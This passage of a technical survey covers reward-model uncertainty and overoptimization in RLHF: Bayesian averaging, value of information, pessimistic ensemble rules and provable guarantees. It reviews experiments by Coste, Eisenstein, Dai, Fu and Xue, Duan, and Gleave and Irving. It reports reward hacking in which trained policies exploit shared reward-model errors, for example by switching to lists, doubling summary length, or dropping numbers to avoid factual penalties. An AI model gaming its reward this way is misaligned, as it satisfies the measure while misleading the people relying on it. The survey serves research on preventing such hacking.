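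Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for decisions that take many steps. They were inferring an expert's reward function from the expert's actions, and they kept a probability distribution over reward functions because the same behavior often fits several. A fixed policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it visits, so the averaging argument still applies. They valued the theorem because it lets a programmer find the best policy for the average reward function instead of solving a much harder minimization problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the theorem to show that its algorithms eventually find the best policy for the posterior.

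A posterior can still improve decisions here, because its average may differ from the best-fitting reward function. For example, an assistant deciding whether to delete some old files might think there is a 60% chance that deleting them is worth 1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while leaving them alone is worth 0. The most probable reward function favors deletion, but the average value of deletion is −3.4, so the assistant should leave the files alone. Once it has computed the average, though, it can discard the rest of the posterior without changing its actions.

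In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this equivalence well known and note that it assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward function. Their game drops that assumption. The other way to avoid the equivalence is to have the agent maximize something other than expected reward.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent receives an answer $o$ before it has to choose a response. The value of the question is the improvement it can expect in its choice:

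$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid o]\Big] - \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]$$

This can't be negative, because the agent could ignore the answer. It is positive only if some answer would make the agent choose differently.

In the earlier example, one candidate reward function scores A a point above B and the other scores it a point below. After one vote for A, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so choosing A gains 0.46 points over choosing B on average. If the agent could learn which candidate was correct, it would choose A in the first case, gaining 1 point over B, and choose B in the second, gaining nothing. Its average gain would then be 0.73 points, which is 0.27 more than it gets by choosing A without knowing.

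One more vote from an ordinary rater would be worth nothing, because the agent could choose A whichever way the vote went. A vote for A would raise the first candidate's probability to 88%, and a vote for B would lower it to 50%, which makes the two responses equally good. An agent can therefore learn a lot about its reward function without learning anything useful for the decision it faces. Two more votes would be worth about 0.09 points, because there is a 20% chance that both will favor B and change the agent's choice.

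The averaging argument fails here because the agent's choice depends on the answer, and the answer depends on the true reward function. If the agent replaced its posterior with the average before asking, it would rate A 0.46 points better whatever the answer was, so it would have no reason to ask.

In an assistance game, uncertainty about reward can change the best action because the human's actions give the agent information about the reward. In Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game", the robot's incentive to defer to the human is the value of the information it gets from the human's decision whether to switch it off.

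A policy in ordinary RLHF training usually can't ask the raters questions. Until developers collect new labels, a policy that maximizes expected reward will act the same with an ensemble of reward models as with a single model that outputs their average.

### Three scores from one posterior

Ensemble penalties depend on aversion to risk, as the worst-case planner in Lavaland did.

Penalizing the spread of the reward models' scores needs a justification. If the scores measured utility in the economist's sense, they would already include people's dislike of risk, and the penalty would count it twice. A developer might still want the penalty because the posterior could be wrong, or because avoiding a disaster matters more than doing well on average.

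Hahami and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They treat the reward for each response as a random quantity with distribution $p$ and look for the single number that should replace it in the usual KL-penalized objective. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, that number is the mean, $\mu$.

A second answer comes from *control as inference*, which treats choosing a policy as a problem in probability. It imagines an event called "optimal" that occurs with probability $e^{r/\beta}$ after a response with reward $r$. (A constant shifts the rewards so that this never exceeds 1.) Starting with the reference policy and conditioning on this event gives $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the same policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective. If $r$ is uncertain, Bayes' rule replaces $e^{r/\beta}$ with its average. The effective reward is then

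$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential gives high rewards more weight than low ones, so this value is at least as large as $\mu$, and uncertainty makes the response look better.

For a cautious answer, Hahami and colleagues add an adversary who can replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$ but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

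The adversary's best choice is $Q \propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. The result is never larger than $\mu$.

If $p$ is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the two formulas simplify to $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ and $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. Take $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The adversary then lowers the average reward from 2 to 0 and pays a cost of 1, for a total of 1. The last column of the table compares this uncertain response with one known to be worth 1.5, when the reference policy produces the two equally often:

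| Rule | Effective reward | How often the policy picks the uncertain response |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2 | 73% |
| Control as inference | 3 | 95% |
| Adversary | 1 | 27% |

All three rules use the same posterior and the same KL penalty. An agent can be explicitly uncertain, use Bayes' rule throughout, and still prefer responses it knows little about, so a developer who wants caution has to add it separately.

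### How the ensemble rules fit in

The adversary's formula also connects the three ensemble rules. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving away from $p$ is so large that the effective reward approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put almost all the probability on the lowest score, which gives worst-case optimization (WCO). Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses only the mean and variance of the scores, so it ignores, for example, whether their distribution is lopsided. If the scores are normally distributed, UWO matches the adversary's formula exactly, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

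Response B's scores are far from normal. Its mean is 2.4 and its minimum is −4:

| $\beta$ | Exact adversarial reward | UWO with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −3.84 | −48.8 |

The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is small, it gives B a far lower score than any reward model did.

Developers still have to decide how pessimistic to be, even though Hahami and colleagues present $\lambda = 1/2\beta$ as a principled default that removes the need to tune $\lambda$. The default uses the same $\beta$ to limit both the adversary and how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two values "need not coincide" and say they set them equal for simplicity. If the adversary's $\beta$ were 2 in the normal example, the effective reward would be 1.75, even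 with the policy's $\beta$ still at 0.5.

When the scores of $K$ reward models are normally distributed, the variance estimated from them has a typical error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five models. In the normal example, the penalty should be 1, but five models could easily give anything from 0.3 to 1.7. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models. For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula that uses only the mean and variance, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

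### What pessimism guarantees

Whether optimism or pessimism makes sense depends partly on whether the agent can still collect data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that an agent that can do so benefits from trying uncertain actions, because it learns their value. An agent with a fixed dataset can't correct an overestimate by trying the action, so the standard approach is to subtract a penalty from the estimates for which there is little data.

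A short argument shows what the penalty achieves. Suppose the developer has an interval around each response's estimated reward, and every true reward lies inside its interval. The pessimistic agent chooses the response with the highest lower end. Call its choice $\hat y$ and the truly best response $y^*$, and let $w(y^*)$ be the distance from the estimate for $y^*$ to either end of its interval. Then

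$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \mathrm{low}(\hat y) \;\ge\; \mathrm{low}(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - 2\,w(y^*)$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2w(y^*)$, however badly it has estimated the other responses. If the best response is worth 2 and its estimate is within 0.2 of the truth, the loss is at most 0.4. An agent that chose the response with the highest estimate could lose much more, because one overrated response can be enough to mislead it. If a response worth 0 has an estimate that could be off by 3, that estimate might exceed the best response's, in which case the agent would lose all 2 points.

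Researchers describe the difference in terms of *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy would produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guarantee for choosing the highest estimate requires good coverage of every policy under consideration, while the guarantee for pessimism requires it only for the policy the agent is meant to match. If the best response is the one with an error of up to 3, pessimism's guarantee allows a loss of up to 6, which makes it practically useless.

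Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee of this kind for RLHF. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with $n$ comparisons, then picks the policy with the best worst case over them. When the comparisons vary in every relevant direction, its loss is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

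$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^* - v)\big\|$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible range of rewards grows. The vector $\phi^*$ contains the average features of the best policy's responses, and $v$ contains those of a reference response. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how the two responses in each comparison differ, much like the matrix in the Bayesian last layer. The first factor halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

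The second factor measures coverage. In the earlier example, where longer responses are usually more accurate, 99% of comparisons might pair a response with one that is a unit longer and a unit more accurate. In the other 1%, the more accurate response is a unit shorter. The factor is about 1 if the best policy gives longer, more accurate responses than the reference response, but 10 if it gives shorter, more accurate ones. In the second case, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

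Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest maximum-likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 points on average, however large the dataset. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. For example, suppose response D is one point worse than the best response and appears in only one comparison, against the best response. The rater has a 27% chance of preferring D. If that happens, maximum likelihood pushes D's score as high as its limits allow, and more labels for other responses wouldn't correct it.

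These results are consistent with the averaging argument. An agent that maximizes expected reward does best on average over the reward functions in its prior, if the prior is right. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues instead holds for whichever reward function in their class is the true one. A developer therefore has reason to add pessimism only if they doubt the prior, in which case they may accept a lower average reward to protect against a bad case.

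The short proof also requires the lower ends of the intervals to be below the true rewards. The lowest score in an ensemble might be above the true reward, as with response C, which all five reward models overrated. Zhu and colleagues use intervals that are valid with high probability under their assumptions, but they note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network.

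### A guarantee without a reward model

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) extends pessimism to direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training a policy directly from comparisons. Its method splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a policy on each. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale and combines them into one policy that weights each response by its lowest probability, so a response gets a high weight only if every policy gives it a high probability on that scale.

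Their bound uses this measure of coverage:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is the agent's target, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the probability of each response in the dataset. If $\pi^*$ always gives one answer, and that answer makes up 10% of the sampled responses, $C^*$ is 10. The corresponding measure for ordinary DPO covers every possible policy, including one that always gives the rarest answer. If that answer makes up one in a million responses, the measure is at least a million. The amount of data needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to these numbers.

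The theorem treats every prompt and response as separate, so nothing the policy learns about one carries over to another. The data requirement grows with the square of the number of possible responses. There are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a developer can't use the bound to estimate how many labels a language model needs. Even for a single prompt with ten possible responses, the theorem requires 27 policies to reach 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues found two or three sufficient in most of their language-model experiments. They describe extending the proof beyond the theorem's simple setting as the most important open problem.

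### When the plain estimate is enough

Zhu and colleagues constructed their four-response case without a KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that adding one can make explicit pessimism unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so it can't put nearly all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

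With this limit, Wu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate needs the same order of data and the same kind of coverage as earlier pessimistic methods. This supports the usual practice of combining one reward model with a KL penalty. However, the limit is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so it gives much less protection when the penalty is weak. The limit doesn't apply to the runs in which Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero. The result also assumes bounded rewards, which rules out the enormous errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

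*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only whether the fitted reward model ranks the best response first. The expected loss from choosing the model's top response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, again without pessimism. The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that under every candidate the best response beats all the others by some minimum margin. If the top two responses were poems of nearly equal quality, the last assumption could fail, although choosing the slightly worse poem would do little harm.

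## Whether ensembles and penalties stop overoptimization

Pessimistic scoring can catch an overrated response only if some member of the ensemble scores it low. Two teams tested real ensembles in 2023 and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues wrote that pessimistic scoring "practically eliminates overoptimization" in best-of-n, and that adding a small KL penalty prevents it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't prevent several kinds of reward hacking.

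### Five reward models and simulated raters

Coste and colleagues recreated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. Because human raters typically disagree about a quarter of the time, the team also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels wrong. They then trained an ensemble of five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments.

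The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) showed no overoptimization in either case. Plain averaging brought similar gains but overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

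The 75% figure overstates the improvement, because a percentage gain in a reward model's score depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. In the same noisy-label runs, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's choice about 58% of the time, whichever of the three rules the ensemble used.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower. For a developer, the paper's most useful result is probably that an ensemble makes it possible to loosen the KL penalty. When the team extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 training steps to 10,000, the ensembles' gold scores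 stayed stable.

The penalty seems to have helped by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses that the members disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% under UWO.

A developer couldn't get the same protection by training five reward models and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. In the best-of-n runs, the model with the highest held-out loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

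In one example from the paper, a policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle and wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The UWO policy's answer was shorter and less repetitive, but it put Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. This is only one example, but a gold model can't penalize this mistake unless it has learned where the airport is.

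### Human labels and separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on comparisons made by people, then grouped them into two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretrained network, while those of a pretraining ensemble each come from a different pretraining run.

The table gives their best-of-n results for summaries. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

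| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped at every size, and pretraining the models separately roughly doubled the benefit. But five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each, 3.85 billion in total, did no better than a single model of 3 billion. On dialogue, however, the same five models did slightly better, winning 79.2% of the time compared with 77.9% for the single larger model.

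The rule for combining the scores mattered less than the choice of members. With the 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensemble, averaging won 90.0% of the time, subtracting one standard deviation won 89.5%, and taking the lowest score won 88.3%. On summaries, the two cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only at the smaller sizes. Averaging ignores disagreement between members, so most of the benefit in these tests came from a more accurate estimate of the reward, and caution added little. The clearest evidence for caution is still the noisy-label experiment of Coste and colleagues, where averaging led to overoptimization and the cautious rules did not.

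Pretraining the members of an ensemble separately helps because members that share a pretrained network also share many errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above the average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. If the models from other runs are closer to the truth, the first model overstated its gain by about half a point, and comparing it with models from its own pretraining run would reveal less than half of that error.

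In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight on the KL penalty. A smaller weight lets the policy optimize harder. These are the larger reward model's average scores for summaries, when the policy trained against models of 770 million parameters:

| Reward used in training | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.03 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
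| Fine-tuning ensemble, averaged | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretraining ensemble, averaged | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

As the weight dropped from 0.03 to 0.01, quality fell for the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble, while the pretraining ensemble kept improving. With members of 220 million parameters, even the pretraining ensemble overoptimized. Its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 over the same range, while a single model's fell from −0.46 to −1.78.

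The larger reward model may score the policies too highly, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to check. The team therefore used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to evaluate the policies trained with the largest reward models. Ensembles also did better than single models in this evaluation, but it showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

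### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues also read what the policies wrote. They found five changes in style that went far beyond anything in the training data, and the ensembles had not prevented them:

- On dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. Lists made up only about 8% of the responses in the preference data, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses.
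- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The same summaries copied more from the posts. The longest passage copied from a post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became much shorter when the reward was for factual accuracy.
- Those news summaries also left out most of their numbers.

The last two are plausible ways to earn reward, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded such summaries, and ensembles improved little on single models for this task.

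The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it for responses far from that data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward these distant responses, which all the ensemble's members may misjudge in the same direction.

For example, suppose that raters slightly prefer longer summaries and that the training summaries are about 30 words long. Five reward models might learn to add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points for each extra word. If the policy doubles the length of its summaries to 60 words, it gains 0.30 points on average. The variance of the five scores is only 0.0018, so UWO with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts less than 0.001. WCO still gives the policy 0.24 points. UWO's penalty grows with the square of the extra length, but the penalized score would keep rising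 until the summary was about 5,000 words longer than the training summaries.

The ensemble in these measurements simply averaged its members' scores. On dialogue, only three of the five members produced policies that wrote lists about half the time, so a rule that gave more weight to the other two might have produced fewer lists. Nobody asked people whether they disliked the lists or the longer summaries. The measurements are good evidence that an ensemble can let a policy drift far from its data, but weaker evidence about how much harm each style change did.

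### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | From the gold model, with 0% or 25% wrong | From people, for summaries and dialogue |
| Ensemble members | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different fine-tuning or pretraining seeds |
| Judge | The gold model that made the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same labels, and PaLM 2 |
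| Reinforcement learning | Scores tracked during a run, usually of 3,000 steps | A separate 20,000-step run for each KL weight |
| Inspection of style | A few sample answers | Length, lists, copying and numbers measured during training |

The source of the labels probably matters most. When a gold model both makes the labels and judges the results, a reward model's only errors come from copying the gold model imperfectly and from incorrect labels, which presumably favor no particular style. Networks with different seeds will often make such errors on different responses, so an ensemble can catch them. People's preferences are harder to copy, because a rater who likes a slightly longer summary doesn't want one twice as long, and the comparisons may never show where the preference stops. Every reward model trained on those comparisons can then learn the same rule and apply it too far.

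Training time may also contribute. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its distance from the starting point. If so, scores tracked during a run could understate how far the reward model can be exploited. The 10,000-step runs partly address this concern, but only for one size of reward model.

The two teams' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that reinforcement learning overoptimizes more readily than best-of-n. The results of Coste and colleagues also show signs of shared errors. WCO overoptimized without a KL penalty, so by their own argument for that rule, all five ensemble members must sometimes have been wrong at the same time.

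### Penalizing distance from the data

Both experiments are now old, and the reward models they optimized against had at most 3 billion parameters each. More recent papers tend to treat ensembles as the baseline to beat. Narrow wins in these papers deserve some suspicion, because the researchers run the baselines themselves and have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that directly represent how far a response is from the preference data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward model outputs the usual score and also the probability of each next *token* (a word or word fragment) in text like its training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token to which the model gives a near-zero probability.

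During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates how much reward the policy can expect from each partly written response. When the policy picks an unsupported token, the method replaces the target for that estimate with the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid the token. Supported tokens keep their ordinary targets. UWO, by contrast, can also lower the reward of a familiar response if the ensemble members disagree about it.

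Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported responses were harder to score. They paired responses from reinforcement learning with responses from the starting policy and compared the reward model's preference with the gold model's. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied 30,000 labels and scored the results. The baselines were ordinary training, a KL penalty, a method that caps the reward at a threshold, and four-member ensembles using WCO and UWO. At all three reward model sizes, the gold score kept rising under the new method and ended higher than under any baseline. Most baselines, including the ensembles,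 overoptimized. Using four members instead of five is unlikely to explain the ensembles' failure, because Coste and colleagues had found little difference between the two.

As the baselines overoptimized, their policies also used many more unsupported tokens, which fits the explanation that reward models fail far from their data. The new method kept the number low. Compared with a KL penalty, it also let the policy move further from its starting point without a fall in the gold score. One would hope for this, since the starting policy and the reward model's data don't cover exactly the same responses.

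The method provably improves the policy until it is the best one, according to the reward model, that uses only supported tokens. The proof therefore offers no protection from the reward model's errors about familiar responses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an unfamiliar prompt might have no supported response at all. Judging support one token at a time could also miss some of the problems that Eisenstein's team found. For example, lists appeared in 8% of that team's preference data, so a policy could write nothing but lists without using an unsupported token. The experiment can't settle this, because the same gold model was again used both to produce the labels and to judge the results.

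### Merging the members into one network

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to keep the benefit of several reward models without the computation needed to run them all. They make eight copies of some layers of one network. One copy processes every token, and a small router selects which of the other seven also process it. Training on preference data makes the copies differ. Afterwards, they merge the copies into a single network of ordinary size by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

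They trained reward models of 1.1 billion parameters on human comparisons and compared the merged model with a single reward model, four-member ensembles and weight averaging. All the policies used the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues had recommended. A 13-billion-parameter gold model, trained on the same human comparisons, measured the policies' quality during training. With the single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it peaked higher and then fell by less.

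Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, compare the final policies' answers. These are the results for their best version, in which the router chose six copies for each token:

| Opponent of the merged model's policy | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained on a single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained on the ensemble's average | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
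| Policy trained with UWO | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Policy trained with WCO | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The merged model beats plain averaging only slightly, and a version that chose four copies for each token lost to averaging, 11.8% to 17.1%. Averaging also did better against the merged model than UWO or WCO did. This compares the ensemble rules only indirectly, but it agrees with Eisenstein's finding that penalizing disagreement adds little to averaging.

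In the first row of the table, reinforcement learning with even the best reward model produced answers that beat the starting policy's only slightly more often than they lost. The single-model baseline may also have been unusually weak. On a standard set of helpfulness comparisons, a single reward model of the same size picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the ensembles picked it about 55% of the time.

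The merged model took no longer than a single model to score a batch of responses, while a four-member ensemble took about four times as long. The merged model's results depend on how much weight the always-active copy receives. At a weight of 0.1, the policy's reward climbed late in training while the gold score fell. A weight of 0.75 gave the highest peak score, and 0.5 gave the best final score. A developer without a gold model would find it hard to choose a weight.

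Merging, like weight averaging, discards the members' disagreement, so the policy gets no information about how uncertain its reward is. If merging works better than an ensemble with a penalty, the benefit comes from training diverse copies.

### A Bayesian reward model and human judges

Duan and colleagues addressed shared errors more directly. Their Bayesian reward model is meant to avoid relying on shortcuts that an ensemble's members would all learn. They tested it on comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. On this set, an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length, compared with 0.12 for the Bayesian model's. They achieved this without specifying length as a shortcut to avoid.

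The Bayesian model was also more accurate than an ensemble. With a 2-billion-parameter network and 40,000 training comparisons, a single reward model chose the preferred response 68.8% of the time on held-out data, an ensemble 69.9%, and the Bayesian model 74.2%. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the figures were 70.3%, 72.2% and 83.6%. With a newer network, the figures on held-out data were closer, at 74.5%, 75.1% and 77.2%. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence about overoptimization, because reward models with nearly identical accuracy can still choose very different responses.

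Duan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bayesian reward model of the same size. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model with the original on a set of difficult prompts, and the trained model won 50% of the comparisons, tied 28% and lost 22%. Two human experts then judged 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One preferred the trained model in 25 pairs and the original in 10. The other was almost evenly divided, preferring the trained model in 26 pairs and the original in 21.

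Human judges avoid the circularity of gold models. In this test, the experts compared the policy trained against the Bayesian reward model with the policy before reinforcement learning, so the result shows that the training improved the answers. Whether an ordinary reward model or an ensemble would have done worse is unknown, because the experts didn't compare policies trained on those.

A reward model that resists one kind of shortcut can still leave a policy worse at something the reward didn't measure. Training a second 8-billion-parameter policy raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 44.9% to 52.4%, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, from 72.5% to 60.7%.

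None of the policies trained in these five papers is a reasoning model or an agent that uses tools. They write summaries, follow instructions or supply the next turn of a conversation, and the reward model scores each completed response. Duan and colleagues expect open-ended settings to expose more varied and adaptive reward hacking, and leave tests on longer conversations, tool use and long tasks to future work. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would bring similar gains if developers kept retraining the reward models on fresh human labels. This matters in practice because new labels can correct an error that every ensemble member shares.

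## Whether ensemble disagreement predicts reward-model error

A penalty on disagreement helps only if reward models disagree more about the responses they misjudge. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) formalizes this condition by assuming that the size of the reward's error can't exceed some function of the uncertainty. Researchers can test a version of this assumption without settling what people value, by taking the raters' preferences as the truth and checking whether disagreement is high where the reward model predicts those preferences badly.

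The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* differed by more than constant shifts in their scores, so their disagreement was real, but it may not have predicted where their scores were wrong.

### Accuracy, calibration and error ranking

*Accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. *Calibration* is how closely its predicted probabilities match the rates at which raters choose each response. If a calibrated model predicts a 75% preference for many comparisons, raters choose the favored response in 75% of them. Penalties rely on a third property, *error ranking*, where the uncertainty estimate is larger when the prediction is further from the truth.

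Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 75% for each of 100 comparisons. Eighty are everyday chat, where the true rate is 80%, and twenty are legal questions, where it is 55%. Overall, raters choose the favored response 75% of the time, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, although it is off by 5 points on chat and 20 points on law. Three different ensembles could produce this same average:

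| Members' predictions on chat | Members' predictions on law | Does disagreement rank the errors? |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 60%, 75%, 90% | Yes |
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 75%, 75%, 75% | No, it is zero everywhere |
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 75%, 75%, 75% | No, it ranks them backwards |

All three have the same accuracy and calibration. An ensemble that predicted 99% every time would also have the same accuracy, with terrible calibration.

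### Summaries and an oracle labeler

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) directly tested whether ensemble disagreement ranks examples by reward-model error, using human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random last layer. For each member, every comparison had an equal chance of counting twice or not at all in training, so each member learned from a different random subset of about half the data.

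Human labels are noisy, so a reward model can predict the right probability and still get an individual label wrong. Gleave and Irving therefore trained an *oracle labeler* on the full human dataset and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities. If the oracle gives a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, the true probability is 70% by construction. They measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. The arbitrary constant in each reward model cancels out of these probabilities.

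Gleave and Irving then calculated the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if both rank the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they have no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, the best result in the paper. They calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. If the two quantities were jointly normal, about 62% of the comparisons with above-median disagreement would also have above-median error, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement therefore gives some information about error, but a penalty based on it would often lower the scores of responses that the reward model had judged accurately.

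Yet the same kind of reward model was well calibrated on human labels, and its calibration improved with more parameters and data. Good calibration therefore didn't guarantee that ensemble disagreement would show where the errors were.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, so it needs relatively few labels, but this also keeps the members similar to each other. Gleave and Irving didn't test this explanation by pretraining several models, but later results from Eisenstein and colleagues with separately pretrained models support it indirectly.

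The experiment covered only summaries. Its largest reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and agreed with human labels about 65% of the time. Gleave and Irving also noticed that the correlation was still rising with ensemble size, and thought thousands of members might be enough.

### Choosing labels by disagreement

If disagreement reveals errors, labels for the most disputed comparisons should be especially useful. Gleave and Irving used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each time taking the most disputed of sixteen random candidates. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing comparisons with predictions closest to 50% didn't help either, perhaps because raters are often split on those and the labels are mostly noise.

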